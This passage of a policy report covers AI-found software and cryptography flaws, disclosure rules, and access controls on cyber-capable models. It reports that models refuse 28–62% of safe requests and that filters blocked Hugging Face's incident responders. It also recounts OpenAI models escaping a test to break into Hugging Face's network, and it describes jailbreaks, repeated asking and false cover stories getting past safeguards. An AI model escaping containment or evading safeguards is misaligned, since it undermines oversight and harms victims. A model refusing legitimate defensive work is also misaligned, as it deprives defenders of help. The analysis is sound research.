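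| Who receives it | The industry ministry, which passes it to the police ministry's alert centre and the national response team | A national response team and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency |

The most important difference is in the fourth row. A Chinese maker must report a flaw even if nobody has used it and no patch exists, and a spy agency would want just that kind of flaw. The rules also forbid finders to give unpublished details to anyone abroad except the product's maker. In 2021, an Alibaba Cloud engineer found Log4Shell, a critical flaw in the Java library Log4j, and told the library's maintainers, as coordinated disclosure requires. China's industry ministry suspended a partnership with Alibaba Cloud for six months because the company had not promptly told the ministry as well.

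Critics call the resulting collection an arsenal. Microsoft argued in 2022 that the rules might let parts of the Chinese government stockpile flaws, and linked the rules to a rise in Chinese groups' use of zero-days, though that rise could have had other causes. Dakota Cary and Kristin Del Rosso gave more direct evidence in *Sleight of Hand* (2023), a report for the Atlantic Council, an American research organisation. They traced how reports of flaws reach a body belonging to the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian spy agency. This shows that the ministry's spies can see the reports, but not which ones they have used. The Chinese government says the rules are meant to get flaws repaired quickly and to stop people from publishing or selling them recklessly. The rules do order makers to repair flaws promptly, but nothing prevents the ministry from pursuing both repair and stockpiling.

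The European reporting duty began on 11 September 2026, with the 24-hour warning that *Policy Pulse* (2026) told manufacturers to prepare for. Dozens of security experts had opposed an early draft of the law in an open letter in October 2023. They warned that it would give many government agencies a running list of unpatched flaws, which would tempt thieves and could be used for surveillance. They asked legislators to ban using the reports for spying or attack, and to require reports only once a fix was available.

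Legislators gave them part of what they wanted. The response team that receives a report can delay passing it to other countries on security grounds, and in exceptional cases ENISA gets only general information at first. The final law does not ban using the reports for intelligence. Even so, the European store is much less useful as an arsenal, because attackers are already using every flaw in it. None of the flaws is secret, and the maker is normally hurrying to fix them. But even a short notice could give a valuable hint to a thief who isn't yet one of the attackers.

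The United States now has a store of flaws as well, but a voluntary one. In July 2026 the White House (2026) launched Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse that collects flaws from companies and open-source projects, checks them and decides which need repair first. Katie Moussouris's company Luta Security objects that a thief does not need to break into a thousand organisations if one "bug jackpot" holds all their flaws. At the launch, according to SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026), officials had not said how they would protect the data or which agency would run the scheme day to day. They argue that shared records prevent duplicate searching and speed up repairs. Experts interviewed for Geller's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026) thought the government had promised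 too much but agreed that help with priorities could be useful.

### The cryptography disclosures of December 2026

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced jointly that, while testing unreleased models, each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had already told the US government and consulted it closely on what to make public. They named no algorithm and withheld their methods and the exact dates of discovery.

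These weaknesses are in mathematics rather than in any one program, so adding a line of code cannot repair them. The owners of every affected system have to replace the algorithm, and two computers can use the new one only if both support it. One available replacement is post-quantum cryptography, which uses different mathematics and is designed to withstand future quantum computers. The companies say that the new weaknesses do not affect the American standards for it. They had planned to switch in several years' time but now plan to do so in the first half of 2027.

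The public learned of this in pieces. On 2 December the NSA told operators of national security systems to speed up the same switch. *Push to Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (gHale, 2026) reports that the agency credited AI companies with disclosing discoveries about systems now in use. *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (The Rupture Brief, 2026) notes that the NSA called the discoveries "a significant threat" on the same day that it stated jointly with two other bodies that they saw no "immediate and widespread threat". Reuters could not reconcile the two statements. They may be compatible, since a weakness that takes great effort to exploit could endanger state secrets long before bank accounts. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes the joint announcement as an attempt to end the confusion, which had already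 shaken markets.

A few days earlier, Anthropic had handled another discovery differently. On 30 November it published four papers on lattice cryptography, the mathematics behind some of the post-quantum standards, with proofs that a computer can check. One describes a new attack that would need a quantum computer, and the other three support the security of some lattice systems. In *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a panel of cryptographers called the Cryptography Incident Review Group concluded that the attack does not break the American standards, but the panel expects it to improve. In July, Anthropic had also published *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), about a proposed signature scheme and a deliberately weakened version of the cipher AES.

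None of the published attacks threatens a system in use, and other cryptographers could check them. The December findings concern systems that people rely on now, so withholding them makes sense, but outsiders must then trust the companies and the governments those companies have told. According to The Record, Britain's cybersecurity agency, which learned of the work from the United States, has confirmed that the discovery is new and valid.

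### What the announcement gives away

An announcement without details is still more credible than most rumours. A rival laboratory can learn from it that the search can succeed and that an AI model can do it, which may be more useful than a technical hint to someone deciding how to spend a large computing budget. The announcement also narrows the search. Most public-key cryptography now in use, which lets strangers communicate securely, relies on a few well-known mathematical problems, so each reassurance about what is safe removes a candidate. The companies ruled out the post-quantum standards, and Bloomingbit's *FT Says OpenAI, Anthropic AI Research Did Not Break RSA-2048...* (2026) relays a *Financial Times* report that one widely used form of encryption was not broken.

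Still, this rumour probably helps an attacker less than the one about cohttp did. The cohttp flaw was a familiar mistake in a small library, whereas mathematicians have studied these problems for decades without finding the weaknesses. Only a laboratory with a very strong model could make much use of the news, and it might well have looked for the weaknesses anyway. Anthropic and OpenAI make this argument when they write that "American labs are not the only research labs". Two companies succeeded separately within months, which supports the argument, although they have not said whether they found the same weaknesses.

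A vague warning about cryptography helps defenders more than one about ordinary software. A website owner who hears only that some image reader has a flaw can do little. A bank that hears that some older cryptography is weak can start replacing it sooner than planned, even without knowing which algorithm is weak or why, because the replacement is ready. The warning can't protect traffic that spies have already recorded, which they may be able to read later if they learn how to exploit the weakness.

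*NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) concludes that organisations should be able to change algorithms quickly instead of relying on any one. That ability would also shorten the time during which a government's secret knowledge of a flaw is dangerous.

### Rules for flaws that AI finds

The US government now knows of weaknesses that it could in principle use against anyone who is slow to switch. There is no public evidence that it has done so, and the NSA's warning pushes possible targets to protect themselves. The 2017 charter seems to apply. It makes the NSA responsible for submitting any flaw in a cryptographic function that the agency has approved, and it lets the board spread protective advice while keeping the flaw secret, much as happened here. The joint announcement does not mention the process.

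None of these rules treats a flaw differently because AI found it. A Chinese maker must still report the flaw within two days, and a European maker need not report it until someone exploits it. The White House order that created the clearinghouse, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, was the obvious place for a new rule. It requires the Treasury to consult the NSA in setting up the clearinghouse, which finds, checks and helps repair flaws, but it has no rule on whether an agency may keep those flaws secret. Forbidding agencies to do so would have answered part of the objection about an arsenal.

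The same order invites developers to give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get them. DiMolfetta (2026), in *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*, reports that the NSA has a key role in this voluntary testing. The order calls for limits on how the government uses the models, but leaves the government to agree on them with the developers. Without a clear limit, the NSA could also learn of flaws by testing how well a model finds them.

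Healey and Daniel (2026) argue in *After the Flood* that the coming surge in AI-found flaws requires changes to the equities process. Daniel's view carries some weight because he was the White House official who insisted in 2014 that the United States did not stockpile zero-days. A simple calculation also supports their argument. If agencies acquired in a year just 1% as many flaws as the 129,000 that Project Glasswing had verified by October, a board that meets monthly would have to consider more than 100 at each meeting.

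AI may also reduce the number of flaws that governments can use. *AI Could Shrink the Supply of Exploits Governments Rely On* (Ofonagoro, 2026) describes how faster discovery could lead software makers to repair flaws that agencies had been keeping. An agency that expects a flaw to be repaired soon gives up less by disclosing it, but also has a reason to use it quickly.

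## Limiting who may use AI to find flaws

An AI model that can find the missing check in the image reader can find it for an engineer or a thief. Nobody knows how to give a model this skill for only one purpose, so developers try to control who can use it. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each offered one version of their strongest models to everyone and another to customers they had vetted.

### Refusals, filters and vetted customers

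The simplest method is to train the model to refuse. OpenAI trained its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex to decline clearly malicious requests, such as requests for help stealing credentials. This stops an attacker who openly asks for help with a crime. It does little to stop one who asks why an image reader crashes on a certain file, because an engineer trying to fix the crash would ask the same question.

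Providers therefore also run filters, which are separate programs that monitor a session for signs of an attack. A filter can stop the session or pass it to a weaker model. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) says the filters on its general models "block most cyber work". When Claude Fable 5 came out in June, the company expected its safeguards to trigger in less than 5% of sessions, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. Both statements can be true because most customers never ask about security, while someone who works on security all day will hit the filters far more often.

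Verified access loosens the filter for people whose identity and work the provider has checked. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology. Organisations that want Mythos for security work have to apply through the Cyber Verification Program, which has had three tiers of access since October.

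OpenAI's equivalent began as Trusted Access for Cyber. In April 2026 the company planned to open it to thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) described this as a shift from restricting what models do to verifying who uses them. Members got GPT-5.4-Cyber, a variant that refused fewer requests and could analyse compiled programs. OpenAI now groups its work for defenders under the name Daybreak, and in August it divided access into Blue and Red tiers, as TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model* reported. Its newest security model, GPT-6 Cyber, came out on 5 November, at first only for selected customers in the Red tier.

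Early access restricts a model only temporarily. Selected defenders get it months before anyone else, as Project Glasswing's members did with Claude Mythos Preview. In June the project added about 150 organisations.

### How well refusals match the danger

Saebo and colleagues used *CyberDualEval* to test whether models help with safe requests and refuse risky ones. For each of 430 flaws, they asked ten models to analyse the code, write a proof of concept and write an exploit. They counted every analysis as safe, along with the 157 proofs of concept that scored 1 or 2 on their weaponization scale. They counted the other 273 proofs of concept and all the exploits as risky. Each model got 587 safe requests and 703 risky ones.

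| Model | Lower-risk proofs of concept refused | Higher-risk proofs of concept refused | Success on risky requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-5.6 Sol | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 93.0% | 75.8% | 21.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 3.8% | 12.8% | 41.4% |
| GLM-5.3, MiMo V2.6 Pro, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (open-weight) | Almost none | Almost none | 59.3–63.6% |

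The last column covers only the requests whose results the researchers could check automatically.

Five of the seven closed models refused every risky request, but they also refused between 28% and 62% of the safe ones. A crude rule that allows every analysis and forbids every proof of concept would refuse 157 of the 587 safe requests, or 27%. GPT-6 Astra refused 28% because it did almost exactly this, refusing only five analyses. Opus 5.5, which refused 62%, must have refused about half of the analyses as well.

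Saebo and colleagues combine the two kinds of mistake into one score by adding the share of safe requests a model helps with to the share of risky requests it refuses, then subtracting 1. A perfect model scores 1, and one that refuses everything scores 0. The crude rule, which ignores how dangerous each proof of concept is, scores 0.733. The best model, GPT-6 Astra, scored slightly lower, at 0.724. The rule also denies maintainers the harmless crash file they need to test a repair.

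The two closed models that helped with some risky requests were bad at choosing which ones to help with. GPT-5.6 Terra hardly distinguished between the safer and riskier proofs of concept, and Opus 4.8 refused the safer ones more often. A perfect score is not possible, because the expert raters did not always agree.

Providers' filters produced 5,586 (99.5%) of the 5,614 refusals recorded for closed models. This doesn't show that the models would have complied with the blocked requests, because the filters often acted before the model could respond. For GPT-6 Astra, 863 of 865 refusals came immediately.

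Slower filters can also stop a model too late. Opus 4.8 worked through an average of about 247,000 tokens before a refusal, and GPT-5.6 Terra through about 367,000. In 12 cases, the filter stopped one of these models after the model had already left a working proof of concept or, in six of those cases, a working exploit in its workspace. OpenAI seems to have tightened its filters since then, as GPT-6.1 Terra's refusals came after about 1,500 tokens on average.

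The three open-weight models refused only 15 of their 3,870 requests. Ten of the refusals came from a filter at the company hosting MiMo, which would not affect someone running the model on their own machines. The three models were also the most useful to defenders at the study's chosen risk threshold, succeeding on 62% to 68% of the safe requests, mostly because they rarely refused. Opus 5.5 succeeded on 78% of the safe requests it helped with.

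The researchers ran each model only once. They also counted a switch to a weaker model as a refusal, so the figures overstate how often a user would get no help. A maintainer whom Opus 5.5 refused might still have got an answer from Opus 5.

### What a stated purpose is worth

An honest engineer whose request is refused will naturally try to explain why they made it. Saebo and colleagues tested the effect of such explanations on five models and 50 of the flaws by adding one of four introductions to each request. The user claimed to be a student with a lab assignment, an engineer on the software's own security team, a tester with a client's written permission, or someone measuring what the model can do.

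The introductions made little difference for GPT-6.1 Sol, Opus 4.8 and DeepSeek. Opus 5.5 became less helpful, agreeing to 39 of the 73 safe requests without an introduction and 27 to 37 with one. GPT-5.6 Terra refused fewer of the 77 risky requests, going from 42 refusals without an introduction to between 16 and 39 with one, depending on the story.

The smaller changes could be chance in a single run, but a fall from 42 refusals to 16 is hard to explain that way. One model became less useful to honest people when they explained their request, while another became more useful to people who lied about theirs. Neither result should be surprising, since anyone can claim to have a client's permission. A provider that wants to treat the engineer and the thief differently needs evidence beyond the user's own claims, such as a verified employer or a record of past work.

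### The refused defenders at Hugging Face

In July 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, found that an autonomous AI agent system had broken into part of its network. The intruder turned out to be OpenAI models that had escaped from a test. Hugging Face wanted AI agents to read the attack log, which had more than 17,000 events, and work out which credentials the intruder had touched and which damage was real rather than a decoy.

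Hugging Face's security team first tried to analyse the log with leading commercial models, which were Claude Opus and Fable according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*. The providers' filters blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands and exploit code. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says such filters "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker". The team switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on Hugging Face's own hardware. The analysis took hours instead of the usual days. Running the model in-house also kept the stolen credentials in the log from leaving the company.

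The team's question contained dangerous material, but the answer they wanted was harmless, since they weren't looking for a new flaw or asking for an exploit. A filter that reacts to attack code will have this problem with almost any investigation of a break-in.

Hugging Face advised defenders to have a capable model ready on their own machines before an incident, but said it was not concluding that commercial models should drop their safeguards. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, went further, telling Fortune that "you can't have your tools refusing to examine malicious payloads" during an attack (quoted in Forlini, 2026, *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*). Delangue's business depends on open models, but his practical point holds regardless, because the verification programmes that Anthropic and OpenAI already had in July help only people who have completed them before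 an attack starts.

Developers also have reasons to accept filters that wrongly refuse defenders. In June the US government used export controls to block the distribution of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, after reports of a jailbreak, a way of getting round Fable's safeguards on cyber tasks. The models came back around the start of July with a new filter that stopped the technique "in over 99% of cases", according to Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*. A provider that weighs only its own losses will set the filter too strictly, because one missed attack can take its products off the market, while refusing a defender leads to some bad publicity and perhaps the loss of a customer.

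The case shows that strict filters hinder defenders when they most need help, while an attacker can avoid the filters by choosing a different model. David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's adviser on AI, cited it as proof that there was "no reason to limit American models" on tasks that Chinese models handle. It doesn't prove that, because GLM-5.2 would have given almost anyone the help it gave Hugging Face, including the next attacker.

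### Who counts as a defender

With verification, a company's admissions process makes the decision instead of a filter. For GPT-6 Cyber, an organisation needs Red-tier access and then a further approval for the model itself. According to TrustList's *GPT-6-Cyber* (2026), it must also use single sign-on and enforce multi-factor authentication through an identity provider, a central service that manages employees' logins. These are sensible precautions against stolen accounts, and a bank already has all of this, but the volunteer who maintains the image reader in the evenings has no employees and no such service. The model also costs $20 per million tokens read and $100 per million written, compared with $8 and $40 for Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2.

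O'Shei (2026), in *Gating GPT-6 Cyber buys time but shifts the risk*, calls the restriction a practical response but objects that the companies inside the programme depend on open-source projects outside it. Independent maintainers end up "on the receiving end of automated discovery tools", getting the reports without the tool that could help them check one or write a patch. According to Baptista and Chen, Z.ai made a similar argument when it launched GLM-5.3, saying that advanced cyber-defence tools should be available to open-source developers and smaller security teams, not controlled by a few companies with closed models. Z.ai gives its models away, so this argument also helps to market them.

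The developers have tried to make up for this. OpenAI offers defenders $1 billion in credits, according to its *Daybreak* page, and its Patch the Planet programme paid for the kind of audit that found the PHP flaws. Money solves the problem of price, but not of who qualifies. A maintainer whose application fails can appeal only to the company that rejected it.

Applicants that do both defensive and offensive work are the hardest to classify. The Next Web's *The AI models finding 10,000 vulnerabilities* cites a TechTimes report that Anthropic had placed about six engineers inside the NSA to adapt Mythos. Unnamed sources said that the agency could use the model to attack networks in countries including China and Iran. If the report is right, "defender" in practice means something closer to a customer that the developer and its government trust. Many Americans might accept that definition, but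 a maintainer in Brazil or India has less reason to, because the same agency might attack their software.

### The case for a head start

Supporters of restricted access can accept a temporary restriction, as long as it lets defenders find and repair flaws before attackers have equally good tools. The image reader's maker patched its flaw on 30 June 2026. If the engineer who found it used a restricted model, and the thief could get an equally capable one only in early September, users had about two months to install the patch before the thief began to search. If both had got the model on the same day, the thief could have found the flaw while the engineer was still writing the report.

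Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), who work for Anthropic, defend Glasswing in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*. They argue that the project let trusted defenders search for flaws before malicious actors had comparable models. Restricted access has continued to produce results since. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Cyber found 81 unknown Firefox flaws that Mozilla rated as high severity, and that Mozilla quickly began to fix them. The same model turned 948 known Linux flaws into working exploits, compared with 166 for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Together, these results make it hard to recommend selling the model to the general public.

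A head start helps defenders less if attackers can find flaws without the best model. The Next Web reports that in May, Google confirmed the first known case of a criminal using an AI model to discover a zero-day and build an exploit for it. Restricting Mythos Preview did not stop the criminal from finding or exploiting the flaw, which let them get past a second login check.

### How long the lead lasts

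The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) measured closed models' lead over open-weight models by matching each new open-weight model to an older closed model with similar cyber skills. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* used 70 short security tasks, with five attempts at each, and simulated attacks on whole networks. One of these attacks has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) separately assessed GLM-5.2 and also found its cyber skills similar to those of Opus 4.6.

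Blanco (2026) reports in *GLM-5.3* that the model produced working exploits in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview.

| Closed model | Open-weight model with similar results | Kind of test | Lead | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, February 2026 | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | Short tasks | 4 months | AISI |
| Opus 4.5, November 2025 | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Short tasks | 5 months | AISI |
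| Opus 4.5, November 2025 | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | Simulated network attack | Just under 7 months | AISI |
| Mythos Preview, April 2026 | GLM-5.3, weights public by early September 2026 | Building exploits | About 5 months | Blanco |

AISI measured the lead at 6 to 10 months in 2025, so it has since shortened. The institute warned that its figures could not be used to predict how quickly open models would match Mythos Preview's large jump. GLM-5.3 matched it within about five months, at least for building exploits. AISI gives less weight to its network simulations because it ran fewer of them and a model may stall there because it has trouble sustaining a long task, even if it has the necessary skills.

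Five months is very little time to patch thousands of flaws, though it is plenty for one. Open-source maintainers still had a large backlog of Glasswing's findings in November, so the companies that repaired their own products probably benefited much more from the head start than the maintainers did.

Restricting access might lengthen the lead by making a model harder to copy. In distillation, a rival sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains a cheaper model on the answers. Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect 16 million exchanges with Claude for this purpose. Limiting access to vetted organisations makes distillation harder. But Z.ai was not one of the three, and Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 by letting the model practise security tasks in controlled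 environments. Restricting access to American models cannot prevent that kind of training.

### After the weights are public

Z.ai briefly restricted GLM-5.3 by holding back the weights, giving selected security partners early access, and training the model to reject malicious tasks. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts these temporary limits with the policies of OpenAI and Anthropic, which still require organisations to register for their most capable security models.

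Once anyone can download a model, its developer can't monitor users, ban them, improve the filter or withdraw the model. Refusal training stays in the weights, but AISI notes that people who have the weights can often remove it easily. They may not need to remove it, since AISI's testers responded to DeepSeek V4-Pro's occasional refusals by just asking again a few times. Fasano and colleagues got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of attempts with simple techniques that did not work on Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has an interest in this finding, but the finding is consistent with *CyberDualEval*, in which GLM-5.3 refused none of its 1,290 requests.

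These models are also cheap. According to AISI, a long simulated attack costs about $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Low prices help the volunteer maintainers whom the verified programmes leave out, and Fasano and colleagues agree that GLM-5.3 can benefit defenders, but low prices help thieves at least as much.

According to Blanco, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert pointed out on 6 October that nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to GLM-5.3 in the month or more since its release. Lambert thinks this weakens the case for banning open models. It does count against predictions of disaster within weeks. But a month is short, and investigators can rarely tell which model an attacker used. Even with the intruder's full log, Hugging Face could not at first tell what had attacked it.

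## Whether more searching favours defenders or attackers

By September 2026, anyone could download a model that built exploits about as well as the one selected defenders had received in April. When both sides can search equally well, the outcome depends on what each can do with a flaw after finding it.

### The case for defenders

When the maker of the image reader adds the missing check, thieves who have already found the flaw can no longer use it, and neither can those who would have found it ten years later. But a thief who finds the flaw first can't stop the maker from repairing it. Schneier wrote in an April essay on his blog, Schneier on Security, that a defender who patches a flaw can "deny it to attackers forever", although this is true only of copies that get the patch.

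Developers can also search a program before they release it, when no attacker has a copy. Fixing a flaw at that stage takes an edit and a test, with no embargo or patch gap. Schneier expects such searches to become a normal part of writing software and thinks new software will therefore favour defenders.

Old software may improve too. Tony Anscombe of the security company ESET argues in WeLiveSecurity's *Black Hat USA 2026* that people could never have checked all the code written in the past 30 years, but that AI might. The number of vulnerabilities found would then peak and fall, and only better models would find new ones. Anscombe concedes that this may be "misplaced optimism".

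Anscombe describes a talk that gives one reason for doubt. Yan Shoshitaishvili and his students at Arizona State University searched the Linux kernel with older GPT models and found about 300 flaws. When they organised the models' work more like Anthropic had with Mythos, they found about 600 in total. After they trained the models on the properties of known flaws, the total reached about 1,000. The Linux kernel is one of the most thoroughly searched programs in the world, yet they found hundreds more flaws each time they improved their method, so the supply was not close to running out.

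Web browsers are a more encouraging case. They accounted for less than 10% of the zero-days that attackers exploited in 2025, far below their share in 2021 and 2022, according to Google's review, *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026). The reviewers think years of work on making browsers harder to attack have helped. They also think attackers have become better at hiding, which would lower the count without making anyone safer.

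### The case for attackers

A thief who wants passwords from a website needs one usable flaw, which may be in any program the site runs. The thief can then try the same exploit on every other site that runs that program. Schneier points out that this spreads the attacker's costs over many targets, while repairing a shared component may require several companies to cooperate. Defenders can also spread their costs, but only if they share what they find.

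Repairs also need people. A model can write the missing check in seconds, but somebody has to make sure the new version still opens every picture customers rely on. Anthropic accepts that its new disclosure deadlines may be too short for some repairs, such as those requiring a change to a technical standard. Many cameras, routers and industrial controllers never get an update.

Meanwhile, programmers keep adding flaws. In April, Schneier described programs that AI writes on demand as "generally filled with vulnerabilities", partly because the people who ask for them often know little about security. Newer models may write safer code, but if AI doubles the amount of new code and halves the flaws per line, users get as many new flaws as before.

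### A stock of 1,000 flaws

A small example shows when faster searching helps. Suppose a program has 1,000 flaws and nobody adds any. Each month, defenders find some flaws and list them, and maintainers repair as many listed flaws as they have time for. Attackers search separately and have a 1% chance each month of finding any given unrepaired flaw, whether or not defenders have listed it. Users install each patch as soon as it is released.

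| Case | Defenders find per month | Maintainers can repair per month | Attackers' monthly chance per flaw | On the list after 10 months | Unrepaired after 10 months | Attackers' expected finds in month 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow search | 10 | 20 | 1% | 0 | 900 | 9 |
| Search matches repair | 20 | 20 | 1% | 0 | 800 | 8 |
| Defenders search faster | 50 | 20 | 1% | 300 | 800 | 8 |
| Both sides search faster | 50 | 20 | 2.5% | 300 | 800 | 20 |
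| Repair speeds up too | 50 | 50 | 2.5% | 0 | 500 | 12.5 |

Finding 20 flaws a month instead of 10 makes users safer, because the maintainers have time to repair the extra 10. Finding 50 makes users no safer than finding 20, because the maintainers still repair only 20 a month and the rest build up into a list of 300 known, unfixed flaws. If attackers get the faster tools as well, users are much worse off than before.

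The total over the program's life follows a simple formula. Let S be the starting stock, c the number of repairs per month and r the attackers' monthly chance. If defenders find flaws at least as fast as maintainers repair them, the stock falls steadily to zero over S/c months and averages S/2 along the way. The expected number of finds by attackers, counting a flaw again if they find it again, is therefore about

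r × S/2 × S/c = r × S² / (2c)

The formula does not include how fast defenders find flaws. When search matches repair, attackers find a total of 0.01 × 1,000² / 40 = 250. When both sides search faster and repair stays the same, the total is 625. When repair speeds up by the same factor as the attackers' search, the total is 250 again, but attackers make those finds within 20 months instead of 50, starting at 25 a month instead of 10. Users are therefore worse off for a little over 14 months and better off after that. If attackers kept their old tools while repair sped up, the total would be only 100, which is the argument for giving defenders a head start.

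New code changes the result because it adds flaws. If programmers add 20 flaws a month and maintainers repair 20, the stock of unrepaired flaws stays at 1,000. If the programmers search their code before release and catch nine flaws in ten, only two a month reach users, and the stock falls by 18 each month.

A long list is more useful than the example suggests, because flaws differ and a maintainer with 300 on the list can repair the 20 that attackers are most likely to use. That requires reliable ratings. Cornelißen relays an analysis in which Claude rated 91.5% of its findings as high or critical, while maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3%. A long list is also dangerous if somebody steals or publishes it. The flaws that defenders find first are often the easiest to find, so attackers are more likely to find them too.

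### Glasswing's repair backlog

Anthropic's figures for open-source software on 2 November 2026 show where the backlog is. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Dashboard Lists 37,966 Vulnerability Candidates, 6,009 Confirmed Valid* (2026) gives the numbers of reviewed and confirmed findings, and Cornelißen gives the number that maintainers had patched.

| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| The models reported a suspected flaw | 37,966 |
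| Outside reviewers checked it | 6,376 |
| They confirmed it | 6,009 |
| Anthropic told the maintainers, in 680 projects | 5,087 |
| The maintainers released a patch | 629 |
| Anthropic's ledger marks it as fixed | 217 |

*Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) breaks down the count of the public ledger from VulnCheck's critical review. Excluding duplicates and withdrawn findings, the ledger held 5,276 flaws. Anthropic had marked 217 as fixed, had reported 4,866 more to maintainers, and had not yet reported the other 193.

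Cornelißen checked the review against Anthropic's own dashboard and found 629 patches, including some for reports the maintainers never answered. By that count, maintainers had patched 12% of the flaws Anthropic reported to them, rather than 4%. The higher figure is the better measure of safety, since a patch benefits users however it is recorded. Roughly 4,450 reported flaws were still unpatched.

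The backlog was also growing. VulnCheck compared the list in early September with the one in November and found 11,813 more findings but only 15 more marked as fixed. Outside reviewers checked about 1,370 findings over roughly the same period, so the models produced more than eight new findings for each one they checked. Anthropic has said it is "bottlenecked on our human capacity to validate these findings". In October it launched OSS Scanner, a free service that lets maintainers request a scan and check the results themselves. Maintainers no longer have to wait for Anthropic's reviewers, but they must do the reviewers' work when they are already short of time. Since 26 October, curl has accepted low- and medium-severity reports only in public, because so many were arriving.

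Duplicates in the ledger rose from two to 1,670 between VulnCheck's two counts. VulnCheck attributes this to delay, since the longer a finding waits, the more likely somebody else is to find and fix it first. If so, the backlog is somewhat less dangerous than it looks, because other defenders have already fixed part of it. But attackers have had the same time to find the rest. When Anthropic publishes its overdue reports, some of the flaws they describe may still have no patch.

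Organisations that control their own code have done far better. Anthropic says it has fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues*, 2026), though nobody outside the company can tell how serious they were. WeLiveSecurity counted 169 flaws covered by Microsoft's monthly release in April and 622 in July, although the July figure may include flaws in other companies' software, as June's did.

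Careful reporting may also help. Cornelißen runs a small AI search service that checks every finding and sends it with a proof. It has reported 120 flaws to 15 projects, an average of eight each, and the projects have fixed 80% of them. Anthropic's average is about the same, at 7.5 per project, so the number of reports from one searcher does not explain the difference in fix rates. Better evidence in each report might explain it, but so might choosing more responsive projects, and Cornelißen has a service to promote.

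### Twice as many recorded flaws

VulnCheck counted 100,222 new CVE records for 2026 by 13 November. Another tracker, CVE.ICU, had 97,664 the next morning, compared with 48,150 for all of 2025 (Cornelißen, 2026, *100.000 CVEs*). Both counts had already passed the total of about 96,000 that experts in September expected by the end of December (Greig, 2026, *Google*).

Josh Bressers of VulnCheck attributes most of the new records to AI search. According to Zero Day Clock, a public scoreboard of such figures, some of the growth comes from more organisations being allowed to issue CVE numbers. A new record means that somebody has found a flaw, but the flaw itself may be old. Twice as many records could therefore mean that software is getting safer, if patches follow, or only that more flaws are known.

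According to VulnCheck, the share of flaws that attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4%. Because the total number of flaws is growing, that share comes to about 670 exploited flaws for 2025 and 1,400 for 2026 up to mid-November. A hospital with the same two administrators as last year has to watch for about twice as many. Abdullahi (2026), in *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000*, concludes that security teams should choose what to patch by known exploitation, exposure and harm to the business, because a severity score is not enough.

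Zero Day Clock does not divide exploited flaws by recorded flaws, because giving more organisations the right to number flaws raises the recorded count but not the exploited count. This is a fair objection to reading much into a steady 1.4%. If the extra records include many trivial flaws, the share of serious flaws that are exploited could have risen.

### Google's study of exploitation

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) covers January 2025 to August 2026. In *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want*, Markovic (2026) reports that monthly disclosures rose from 5,045 in January 2026 to 10,740 in August. Markovic also reports that Google saw attackers exploit only 0.23% of the flaws disclosed in those eight months. VulnCheck's figure is six times as high, probably in large part because it also counts attacks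 on VulnCheck's own decoy servers.

Google counted 127 exploited flaws in all of 2025, or about 10.6 a month, and 141 in the first eight months of 2026, or about 17.6 a month.

| Exploited flaws per month | 2025 | January to August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All | 10.6 | 17.6 |
| Zero-days | about 8 | about 11 |
| Flaws exploited only after a patch or disclosure | about 2.6 | about 6.6 |
| Flaws that Google rates as high risk | 2.3 | 9.4 |

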